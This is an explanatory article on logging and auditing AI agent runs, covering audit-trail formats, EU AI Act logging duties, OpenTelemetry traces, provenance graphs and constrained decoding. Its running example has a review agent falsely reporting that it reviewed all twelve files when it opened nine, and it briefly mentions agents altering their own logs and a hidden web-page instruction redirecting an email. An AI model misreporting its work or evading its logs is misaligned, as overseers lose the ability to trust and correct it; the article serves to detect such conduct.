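To find out why an agent acted as it did, an auditor needs to know which instructions were still in the model's context at the time. Suppose Dana tells the agent at the start not to edit `config.py`. Later the harness condenses the conversation, and the shorter version omits her instruction. If the agent then edits the file, a log with only the original request makes this look like disobedience, even though the instruction was no longer in the model's context.

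Programs that condense a conversation often lose the user's constraints. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such programs kept on average only 17% of them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose a record for every point where a harness moves or rewrites information. When the harness condenses a conversation, the record lists which constraints were kept and which were dropped, with a pointer to the full text.

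One study tested which fields mattered most by injecting faults into 120 agent runs and having a program trace each fault to the step that caused it. The program found the right step in 98.3% of the runs when it had the full set of fields, and in 16.7% when it had only a log of tool calls.

| Fields removed from the full set | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Before-and-after records of rewritten text | 83.3% |
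| Authorisation and the links between saved states | 65.0% |
| Sources, digests and trust labels for each piece of text | 48.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose the six kinds of fault and also designed the fields that reveal them, so a score near 100% is unsurprising and is weak evidence about faults that nobody anticipated. The drops are more informative, because they suggest that a list of actions is not enough to identify causes reliably unless it also links each action to the information behind it. The size of the drops still depends on the mix of faults, which here was 20 runs of each kind.

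A log needs little storage if it contains digests and pointers instead of full text. The records in this experiment averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand entries. Full text takes more space, and screenshots can bring the total for a long run to hundreds of megabytes or more.

### How published formats compare

Several groups have proposed standard sets of fields, but for different kinds of investigation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers the life of a model inside an organisation, from selection and training to deployment and monitoring. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. A complaint arrives months later, and investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt template and settings it used, and who approved its release.

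Their core schema has fields for the event, time, system, actor, model, dataset and deployment, as well as protection against alteration. It has no field for a run or for the run that started it. Tool arguments could go into a general field called `details`, but an auditor cannot count on finding them there unless an organisation requires them. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise the listed events for covering training and deployment but not the tool calls, retries and handovers inside an agent's run.

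*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) focuses on an agent's run. It requires every record to have twelve fields, including identifiers for the agent and session, the type of action, its outcome and a link to the previous record. The model's name is optional, so a record can conform to the format without showing which model made a decision.

The table compares these two formats with the records that Shah and Kathrotia propose.

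| Information | LLM audit trail (Ojewale) | Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Transfer records (Shah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | No core field | Mandatory session identifier | Session and step |
| Model | Core field | Optional | Acting component, without a version |
| Instructions | Prompt template, in deployment events | Digest of the configuration, recommended | Digests of rule files and tool descriptions |
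| Tool arguments | No core field | Digest only | Recorded |
| Approval | Separate event with owner and reason | No dedicated field | Identifier and number of uses |
| Delegation | No core field | Separate record | Task, permissions and result |

Ojewale and colleagues give the fullest treatment of human decisions. Their format has separate events for approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements, such as one about a dataset's licence. Each event records who made the decision, what it covers and why they made it. The reason is free text, which is suitable because a person has to judge whether it was good, although a program can check that an approval exists. An organisation can also require an approval event before every deployment event, which is the same kind of rule as the one about Dana's repository. Evidence for the format is still limited. They have built a small software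 library to show that it is workable, but they leave tests with real auditors to future research.

Sharif puts more weight on privacy and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail. The record of a tool call contains only a digest of the arguments, which doesn't reveal the file path. An auditor could see that an agent called `write_file` but not whether the target was in the repository, so the trail alone could not show whether the agent followed Dana's rule. An organisation that wants to keep the arguments must hold them in a separate system. Shah and Kathrotia also divide the data this way, but their design includes the second store, which uses access controls or encryption to protect the full text that reviewers need.

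An auditor also needs to know when the harness wrote each entry, because an entry written after an action can show that the action happened but not that anyone checked it beforehand. The August 2026 version of Sharif's draft therefore adds a mandatory field, absent from the March version, that states whether the entry came before, during or after the action. An entry about a decision to refuse an action must come before the action would have occurred. For high-risk systems, a payment needs one entry for the authorisation and another for the result. The software that writes the entry also sets the new field, so the field alone doesn't prove the timing. An auditor can check it against an independent timestamp, which Sharif recommends for systems with stronger identity checks.

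Some fields in Sharif's format may be self-reported. In a worked example from the March version, an agent approves a £500 transfer, and the record lists a confidence of 0.97 and two alternatives considered. Unless other software calculated those two values, they are the agent's own unverified claims.

An agent that keeps its own log could omit or alter entries, so Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log, except for agents with weak identity checks, which may record their own actions. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every party record its own part. The user's system records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and handovers, and outside services record what they carried out. Each request carries a shared identifier so that an auditor can link the records.

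An example from Kühlewind and Birkholz shows why one party's log may not be enough. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. The user's log might show a correct request and a bad result, but only the other parties' records could show where the requirement for a cheap flight was lost. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest that a separate proposal, Verifiable Agent Conversations, could supply the format for recording what users and agents say to each other.

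Sharif's document and the one by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Neither is a standard, and the IETF has endorsed neither. A draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft describes what the author hopes it will become.

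### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that reviews code for Dana's team would not normally be among them. Three articles set out the main duties:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime |
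| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so the six-month minimum is not always enough. The Act lets other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, set a different period.

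Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's logs must help people identify situations where the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after its release and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The Act prescribes no file format, and it lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

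Providers therefore have to work out which fields their own systems need. A list of tool names and times might count as automatic recording and still leave a deployer unable to tell whether the system operated as intended. The questions from Nian and colleagues can help providers choose fields, but meeting their conditions would not by itself establish compliance with the Act.

Sharif's draft is unreliable on these duties. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, but the requirement is in Articles 19 and 26. It also says that Article 12 requires logging to follow recognised standards or common specifications, which the adopted article does not. The draft recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for twelve months, longer than the legal minimum, because audits and investigations can start late. In the mortgage example, a complaint in the eighth month could arrive after the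 bank had lawfully deleted the relevant logs.

The draft's August 2026 date is also outdated. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

Technical standards could eventually give providers a common format. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, although Sharif describes it as a standard for life-cycle processes. An international standard is not legally binding just because it covers the same subject as the Act. Providers are presumed to comply with the Act if they follow harmonised European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, but they may meet the requirements in another way.

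## How a run is recorded as linked events

Dana's example log is a flat list of five entries in time order. None has a run identifier, so if two agents had shared the log, a reader could not always tell which entries belonged to which agent. Software engineers faced a similar problem when a single web request began passing through many services. They solved it by giving each operation an identifier and a pointer to the operation that started it. The record of one operation is called a span, and the spans from one run make up a trace.

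### What happens when a span opens

Instrumentation is code that creates spans, usually by wrapping the functions that a program calls. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, set out the steps for a Python package that wraps an agent's functions. Each time the agent's software calls a wrapped function, the wrapper does the following:

1. It takes the trace identifier of the operation already under way, or creates one if there is none, and generates a new span identifier.
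2. It records the start time, the function's name and a summary of the arguments.
3. It runs the original function.
4. It records how long the function took and a summary of the result, or the error if the function failed.
5. It hands the result or the error back to the caller.

A child span shares its parent's trace identifier and stores the parent's span identifier. It doesn't copy the parent's other details, so a program may have to follow the parent identifiers upwards to find which agent made a tool call.

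An exporter then sends finished spans in batches to a database or a viewer such as Jaeger, which draws them as a tree. AlSayyad and colleagues designed their package so that a failed export never stops the agent. The package falls back to a local file, because otherwise the agent could finish its work while its trace was lost. Teams can also save space by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is reasonable for finding slow services but makes it impossible to audit the runs whose traces were discarded.

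### The payments review as a span tree

Here is Dana's review as a trace. The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data.

```
invoke_agent reviewer-1            10:02:11 to 10:07:15
├── chat model-x                   requests the first five files
├── execute_tool read_files        10:02:19, five files opened
├── chat model-x                   requests four more
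├── execute_tool read_files        10:04:40, four files opened
├── chat model-x                   requests a write to review.md
├── execute_tool write_file        10:07:02, review.md saved
└── chat model-x                   writes the final report
```

The tree adds the four model calls, which the flat log left out. The second `read_files` span might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```json
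{"trace_id": "t-41", "span_id": "s-05", "parent_span_id": "s-01",
 "name": "execute_tool read_files",
 "start": "10:04:40", "end": "10:04:41",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
   "gen_ai.tool.name": "read_files",
   "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call-2",
   "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments":
     {"paths": ["fees.py", "ledger.py", "limits.py", "models.py"]},
   "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {"opened": 4, "failed": 0}}}
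```

If the spans are in a PostgreSQL database, Dana's colleague can ask which files the agent opened:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT f.path
FROM spans s,
     jsonb_array_elements_text(
       s.attributes -> 'gen_ai.tool.call.arguments' -> 'paths'
     ) AS f(path)
WHERE s.trace_id = 't-41'
  AND (s.attributes ->> 'gen_ai.tool.name') = 'read_files'
  AND (s.attributes -> 'gen_ai.tool.call.result' ->> 'failed') = '0';
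```

The query finds every `read_files` span in the trace that had no failures and returns the nine file paths in those spans' arguments. To find the three missing files, a program also needs the list of all twelve. OpenTelemetry has a standard field for the text of Dana's request but none for a list of files to cover, so the harness's developer would have to add one.

The query depends on every span having the right trace identifier. Suppose `reviewer-1` gave the second batch of files to a subagent, `reviewer-2`. If the harness passes on the trace identifier, the subagent's spans appear under their own `invoke_agent` span and the query still returns nine names. If the subagent starts a new trace, the query returns only five names, and nothing in the result shows that four are missing.

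Traces often break in this way when an agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, because the agent's software produces one trace and the tool's server produces another. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that both sides can fix this by passing the trace identifier with each request, which nests the server's span under the agent's. Greptime sells a database for such records, so it has an interest in their adoption, but OpenTelemetry's documents support its account of the main span types.

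### OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the attributes of a span. The main ones for agents are in two documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Recorded only on request |
|---|---|---|---|
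| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | Agent's name, identifier and version | Standing instructions |
| `invoke_agent` | Running an agent on a task | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `chat` | One call to a model | Provider, model requested, model that answered, amount of text processed, reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
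| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool | Tool's name and type, call identifier, any error | Arguments and result |

The conventions record the requested model separately from the model that produced the response, because a general name such as `gpt-4o` can lead to a particular dated version. An auditor needs the dated version to reproduce a result. The provider's name is less reliable. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so instrumentation may record "openai" when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry asks only that the name reflect the information available to the software.

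The conventions require very little. A model-call span must name the operation and the provider, while a tool span only has to name the operation. The attribute for the tool's name is recommended, although Greptime reports that version 1.41 requires the name in the span's title. None of these spans has a standard attribute for an approval or a file's digest, so even if a trace fully follows the conventions, Dana's team may be unable to tell whether somebody approved the write to `review.md`.

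When an agent runs on another company's service, the caller's `invoke_agent` span records the request, but the steps inside the remote agent appear only if that company supplies its own spans.

### Why the text is missing by default

OpenTelemetry tells developers of instrumentation not to capture instructions, messages, model outputs, or tool arguments and results unless a user opts in. This content can be large and expensive to store, and it may contain legally protected personal data. The engineers who watch for slow or failing services may also have no right to read customers' messages.

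With the default settings, the query for Dana's files returns nothing. The trace still shows two runs of `read_files`, but not their arguments. A careless reader could conclude from the empty result that the agent opened no files.

A developer who needs the content can put it on the spans or store it elsewhere with a reference on each span. OpenTelemetry suggests putting it on the spans when volumes are manageable, such as in testing, and storing it separately in production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage lets a team give auditors access that its engineers don't have, and save content even for traces that sampling would drop. However, OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common way to write the reference, so each team has to document its own. Instrumentation may also shorten long messages, so that the record contains less than the model received.

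### Where the conventions stand

The agent, model-call and tool conventions have the status "Development", so their names and structures may still change. Version 1.37 already renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and replaced a separate event for each message with three attributes holding the instructions, inputs and outputs. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry told older instrumentation to keep producing its old fields until a user opts in to the new ones. A query for `gen_ai.provider.name` can therefore miss spans from an older library that is working as intended.

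In 2026 the project also moved the conventions to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice on its website, confirms this and says the project no longer maintains the old pages, but gives no date for the move. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing access to models, the definitions left the main repository in version 1.42.0. Greptime still listed 1.41 as current on 9 May, so the definitions left after that. OpenTelemetry had created the new repository by 22 May. Greptime found no public timetable for a stable version in May, and TrueFoundry was still calling the new set of definitions unreleased in August. A team that adopts the conventions now should record which version it uses, because an auditor may read the trace years later.

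### PROV-AGENT and the links between data

A span tree links operations to one another. It is less suited to tracing data, because each span has one parent, whereas `review.md` may draw on nine files. PROV-AGENT, the extension of PROV that Souza and colleagues published in August 2025, stores a run as a graph instead. These are its main types:

| PROV-AGENT type | Kind of thing in PROV | Example from the 3D-printing workflow |
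|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | Agent | The agent that chooses control settings |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One run of the tool that assesses a layer's options |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One query to GPT-4o |
| `Prompt`, `ResponseData` | Entity | The text sent to the model and its reply |
| `DomainData` | Entity | Sensor readings, scores and the agent's decisions |

Ordinary computing steps are part of the same graph, so a query can follow the links from a sensor reading to a model's reply and then to the next stage of the work. The graph can also record which computer ran each step and how much load the step put on it.

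Flowcept, an open-source system, captures this information once a developer makes two small changes to the code. A marker above a tool's function, `@flowcept_agent_tool`, records the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. In the printing workflow, the tool queries the model, so Flowcept links the tool run to that query with `wasInformedBy`. Flowcept collects the records from different computers while the work is running and merges them in one database. The first implementation stores only the agent's name and identifier, not the version of its code.

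For their evaluation, Souza and colleagues ran their queries on an imitation of the planned 3D-printing workflow, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The planned workflow spans a printer, a supercomputing centre and a cloud-hosted model. For each layer, sensors collect data on the metal part, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, and a program scores them. The agent then picks one, taking its earlier decisions into account.

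Suppose an engineer discovers that the agent made a bad choice for layer 2. Souza and colleagues show how the graph can answer five questions:

- Which data led to the decision, all the way back to the sensor readings?
- Which options and scores did the agent have, and what reasons did the model give?
- What exactly were the prompt and the response?
- Which later steps used the decision?
- Where did the faulty data enter, and what did it reach?

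With a flat log, the engineer would find entries from around the right time and have to work out which prompt belonged to which layer. That would be difficult in a print with thousands of layers and records from several sites. If every entry identified its inputs and outputs during the run, a program could build the graph from the log and support the same queries.

Each layer's decision uses the previous one, so a forward search from layer 2 reaches every later layer, whether or not the mistake affected it. The engineer can use the result to decide where to look for damage. The model's "reasons" also need care because they are self-reported. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that the queries are possible, but it doesn't measure how complete the records were or how much the capture slowed the work.

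### AgentTrace and recorded reasoning

The AgentTrace package puts more emphasis on the model's stated reasoning. It has no connection with Agent Trace, a format from the code-editor company Cursor for marking which code an agent wrote. AlSayyad and colleagues sort events into three "surfaces":

| Surface | Contents | Main destination |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Calls to the agent's functions, with durations and results | Local file and OpenTelemetry |
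| Cognitive | Prompts, replies, stated reasoning, plans and confidence estimates | Local file and OpenTelemetry |
| Contextual | Web requests, database queries and other outside operations | OpenTelemetry, with an optional local copy |

Every event has an identifier, a time, a surface, and trace and span identifiers. A reviewer can therefore find a plan and the web request that followed it in the same tree, although the plan is still self-reported.

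The package could also fail to record what Dana's colleague needs. Operational events contain summaries, such as the number of arguments and the type of result, so they might show that `read_files` ran but not which files it read. The package automatically captures outside operations made through common libraries for web requests, databases and caches, but the developer would probably have to add code to record local file reads.

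AlSayyad and colleagues say that their package leaves the agent's logic unchanged and adds little overhead, but they report no measurements. The wrapper removes any marked reasoning section from a reply and returns only the cleaned answer, which is more intrusive than they suggest because later code that expects the full reply won't receive it. Their claim to have set the first open standard for agent logging is also hard to accept, since OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI dates from April 2024.

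### Order does not show dependence

In their survey of execution provenance, Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations, because one step can come before another without affecting it. They define nine relations, which fall into four families according to how somebody can establish them:

| Family | Relations | How to establish one | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | Usually read it from the log | A tool run used `fees.py` |
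| Derivation | Derive | Check whether one item's content is a transformation of another's | A finding in `review.md` paraphrases a comment in `fees.py` |
| Causal | Trigger, depend on | Usually change something and run the step again | Without that comment, the agent would have missed the defect |
| Semantic | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare what the two items say | The code in `fees.py` bears out the finding |

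More detailed logging doesn't show that a procedural relation is causal. Wang and colleagues therefore advise a team that needs causal evidence to log at the step level and spend the rest of its budget on replaying runs and careful human annotation. One replay may prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

Recording the links between events matters most when an agent reads something untrustworthy. If an agent opens a web page and later sends an email, a flat log may record both events without showing whether the recipient's address came from the user or from an instruction hidden in the page. If the harness kept the full text, an investigator could search for the address in the user's messages and in the page. Finding it only in the page would strongly suggest that it came from there, but wouldn't prove it.

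The survey is a limited guide to the field because it covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently checked the coding. The argument about dependence doesn't rely on that selection, though, because it follows from what a log records.

### Instrumentation sees only what passes through it

Suppose the agent writes a short script that searches all twelve payment files for a risky function, and runs it with a command-line tool. The trace contains one span for the command but doesn't list the files the script opened, so the query for `read_files` misses them.

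A monitor in the operating system would record all twelve files being opened. But its records wouldn't show that the files belonged to Dana's review, and they might not show whether the files' contents ever reached the model.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote the provenance survey, found the same trade-off in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026. Most logging systems run inside the agent's own software, where they can record which task and agent an action belonged to. A smaller number monitor the agent from outside. AgentSight, for example, observes the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and its effects on the operating system, without changing the agent's code. Outside monitors catch actions that internal logging misses, but someone then has to match those actions to the right agent and task.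 The review cites only two systems that combine both kinds of evidence.

The survey also finds that existing systems usually record inputs, results and timings, but record permissions and reasons much less consistently. Software can copy the first group automatically during a run, while a developer has to deliberately attach permissions and reasons to an action. Some tools try to reconstruct missing reasoning afterwards from the inputs and results. This can help a reader, but the reconstructed reasoning was never part of the run.

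### One field name can have two meanings

Two traces in the same format can record different token counts for the same call. The attribute `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should count all the tokens (units of text) in a prompt, including those the provider reads from a cache of earlier prompts. In one of Greptime's examples, a call uses 2,841 input tokens, of which 1,523 come from a cache. A library that left out cached tokens would report 1,318 under the same name. Providers count and bill tokens differently, and OpenTelemetry had to add guidance for calculating this number with Anthropic's models.

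A discrepancy in the `opened` field would matter more to Dana. One tool might count every file it opened, and another might count only files whose full text it returned. A query that added the two counts would run without an error but give a meaningless total.

Log-analysis tools often convert records from different systems into a common format. In their log-analysis survey, Wang and colleagues warn that a shared structure doesn't make the records equivalent in meaning, because somebody still has to decide how each source's events map to the common types. One system they describe, FOAP, uses a language model to do the conversion and keeps the original events alongside the converted ones. In a test of the prototype, conversion succeeded less often as the events became more varied, but a reviewer can at least check a doubtful conversion against the original event.

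## How an agent's output is put into fixed fields

Spans and logs record what the harness and tools did. The model writes the final report, which is free text unless the harness requests another format. A harness can get named fields from the model, such as the `files_reviewed` count in Dana's log, in three ways.

The simplest way to get an agent's output into fixed fields is to describe the format in the prompt. This needs no extra software, but the model can add a sentence before the opening brace or leave out a field. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt alone asked for the format, 55.7% of their responses were in the right format.

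The harness can also check each response against a schema and send back any that fail, along with the error. This catches missing fields and wrong types, but each retry requires another call to the model. The record can also end up wrong if the harness keeps only the version that passed. Suppose the model has reviewed 9 of 12 files and writes `"files_reviewed": "9 of 12"`. The checker rejects this because the field must hold a number, and the model replies with 12, which is incorrect.

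The third way is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing invalid output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer developers a version of it.

### How constrained decoding works

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick:

1. Before the model starts writing, software compiles the schema into a grammar, which determines the tokens that may come next at each point in the output.
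2. The model calculates its probabilities as usual.
3. The software masks every token that would break the grammar, which sets its probability to zero.
4. It renormalises the other probabilities, dividing each by their sum (Z) so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, moves to the next point in the grammar and returns to step 2.

Suppose the agent has read nine of the twelve payment files and the model has just written `"files_reviewed":`. The schema requires a whole number. For simplicity, assume that only three tokens could come next.

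| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `12` | 0.40 | Yes | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| `9` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 |

The mask removes the answer with the wrong type, but the false number is still four times as likely as the true one, because the grammar contains no information about how many files the agent opened.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use the same arithmetic to prove that the mask does no harm by itself. For an answer Y of T tokens that the grammar allows:

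```
P_constrained(Y) = P(Y) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it is never more than 1, and dividing by it can't make Y less likely. In the example, the chance of the correct answer doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

The proof assumes the same prompt and the same preceding reasoning with and without the mask. It also assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer, and a badly designed schema can break that assumption. If a `status` field accepts only `complete` or `failed`, a model that read nine of twelve files has no accurate value to write. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as incorrect, which makes sense for a program that has to parse the answer, although a person could still have read it.

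### A form for the payments review

Here is a schema for a form that Dana's agent could fill in when it finishes. It uses JSON Schema, a common notation for describing JSON data.

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "files_reviewed": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 12},
   "files_skipped": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
   "defects_found": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0},
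   "notes": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["files_reviewed", "files_skipped",
              "defects_found", "notes"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The agent might return this:

```json
{"files_reviewed": 12, "files_skipped": [], "defects_found": 2,
 "notes": "fees.py rounds an amount twice. Fix that one first."}
```

The form passes every check in the schema, but its first two fields are self-reported and, like the count in Dana's log, false. The maximum of 12 would have blocked a claim of 13 files, but it can't block a false claim of 12. The advantage over a sentence is that a program can compare the number with the log:

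```python
opened = set()
for entry in log:
    if (entry.get("tool") == "read_files"
            and entry["result"]["failed"] == 0):
        opened.update(entry["args"]["paths"])

if form["files_reviewed"] != len(opened):
    print("claimed", form["files_reviewed"], "opened", len(opened))
```

This prints "claimed 12 opened 9", and Dana's team could run the same check on thousands of reviews. If the form required a list of paths instead of a count, the program could also identify the three files that the agent claimed but never opened.

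The harness could fill in the count itself, but the model's value is worth collecting as a test of the report. If the agent is wrong about its coverage, Dana has a reason to check its other claims. The agent can use the `notes` field for explanations that the harness can't supply.

Required fields can lead a model to invent values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model working from a prompt can leave a difficult field empty, while constrained decoding makes it produce every required field. In the form above, a model that has lost count must still write a number. Changing the type to `["integer", "null"]` would let it write `null` instead, which is easier to spot than an invented number.

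### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Many developers worry that strict formats make models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this, found that strict formats could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks but improve it on classification, where a fixed set of options prevents stray answers. When a model answered freely and a second step converted the answer into the required format, accuracy was almost the same as with free text.

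Lee and colleagues tested whether the loss came from the prompt or from the mask. They compared free text with four formats, including JSON, on mathematics, science and logic problems. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Only about half of the combinations they tested showed a statistically significant change.

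Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models, all small or fast versions. Three of them lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points of accuracy in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON caused no such drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON.

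In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested the mask more directly with open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. They kept the prompt and expected format the same and only turned enforcement on or off. Accuracy was consistently as good or better with enforcement on. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also ruled out impossible answers. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four names, and the schema required exactly four letters. Forcing a particular way of reasoning was less reliable. Making responses begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

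The evidence no longer supports a general claim that constrained decoding harms reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* was right that reasoning inside a rigid format can be worse than reasoning in free text, but the token mask that enforces the format seems to be a minor cause of the difference. The effect of the format itself is also disputed, and *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

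Very small models are the main exception. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters a set of short logic, arithmetic and text problems. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid output from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The practical loss was smaller than the drop in accuracy, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in JSON that a program could not use. One of the three models became more accurate under enforcement.

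In Ray's second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar bookings. Its output was always valid, whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Almost every failure was a wrong duration. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

This result is hard to reconcile with the proof from Nguyen and colleagues. If the output was already valid, the mask should have had little to remove. Perhaps the prompts differed, or the decoder enforced details that the validity check ignored, such as the order of the fields. The test also covers only one small model, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models behind most coding agents. It does show why a team should measure whether the values are correct separately from whether the output is valid.

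### Valid output with wrong values

Larger models have the same gap between form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from 5,000 sets of text passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. Every model received the material as text, so weak image or audio processing could not explain its mistakes. The best scores for correct values were 83.0% on the passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings.

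Ferguson and colleagues used 35 PDF documents and six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Singh and Ray.

| Test | Output that fits the schema | Correct content |
|---|---|---|
| Ray: calendar bookings, schema enforced | 100% | 48.0% of bookings |
| Singh: GPT-5.4 on text passages | 99.9% | 82.5% of values; 48.6% of whole responses |
| Ferguson: six models on sports results | 90% | 12.5% of fields |

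The scoring accounts for part of the gap. Singh and colleagues require an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong when the reference answer is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. The 12.5% is low partly because one discrepancy in a long list of athletes can fail the whole field. But many errors are real. In one meeting, the speakers set a target age of "15 to 35 years" and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error that no schema check would catch. Singh and colleagues work for a company with its own model in the ranking, though that model did not come first.

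In a small test on the meetings, enforcing the schema did little to correct the values, changing the accuracy of three models by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The meetings may be the closest match to an agent filling in a form about its run, because the agent also has to find facts in a long transcript. None of these studies tested that task directly.

Enforcement can also fail before the model writes anything, because each provider supports only part of JSON Schema and may reject a schema that is too large or complex. Ferguson and colleagues made 210 extraction attempts with the schema in the prompt and another 210 with the providers' enforcement. Putting the schema in the prompt produced valid output in 51% of attempts, compared with 37% for enforcement.

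The drop came partly from a 31-field schema for résumés. Models produced valid output 62% of the time when the schema was in the prompt, but all three providers rejected the schema when asked to enforce it. A 369-field schema for financial filings produced no valid output with either method. Enforcement did help in some cases, for example raising GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers from 6.2% to 51.0%.

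These results date from February 2026, and providers may have changed their limits since. A four-field form like Dana's is unlikely to cause problems, but a form with an entry for each of several hundred files might, because long outputs caused many of the failures. A team should test its schema with the provider it plans to use and keep the prompted version as a fallback.

### Free text first, fields afterwards

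The usual remedy is to let the model work in free text and ask for the fields at the end. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with answering directly in the required format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the text the model has to process.

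Nguyen and colleagues also found that free reasoning usually worked better than a "reason" field inside the JSON. On the last-letters task, answering freely and then converting to JSON beat reasoning within JSON for five of six models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a larger model did the converting. They also tested a single-response method that takes less compute, in which the model reasons freely and the decoder enforces the schema only for the answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens.

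An agent that fills in a form at the end of its run has already done most of its reasoning, over many tool calls. The form is therefore likely to reduce accuracy less than it does in these tests, where the model often had to solve the problem and format the answer at the same time.

The agent can also deliver both a written report for Dana and a form for her team's software. But if a second call produces the form from the report, the form will repeat the report's mistakes. If the agent wrote "I reviewed all files" in the report, the form will probably contain `"files_reviewed": 12`, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

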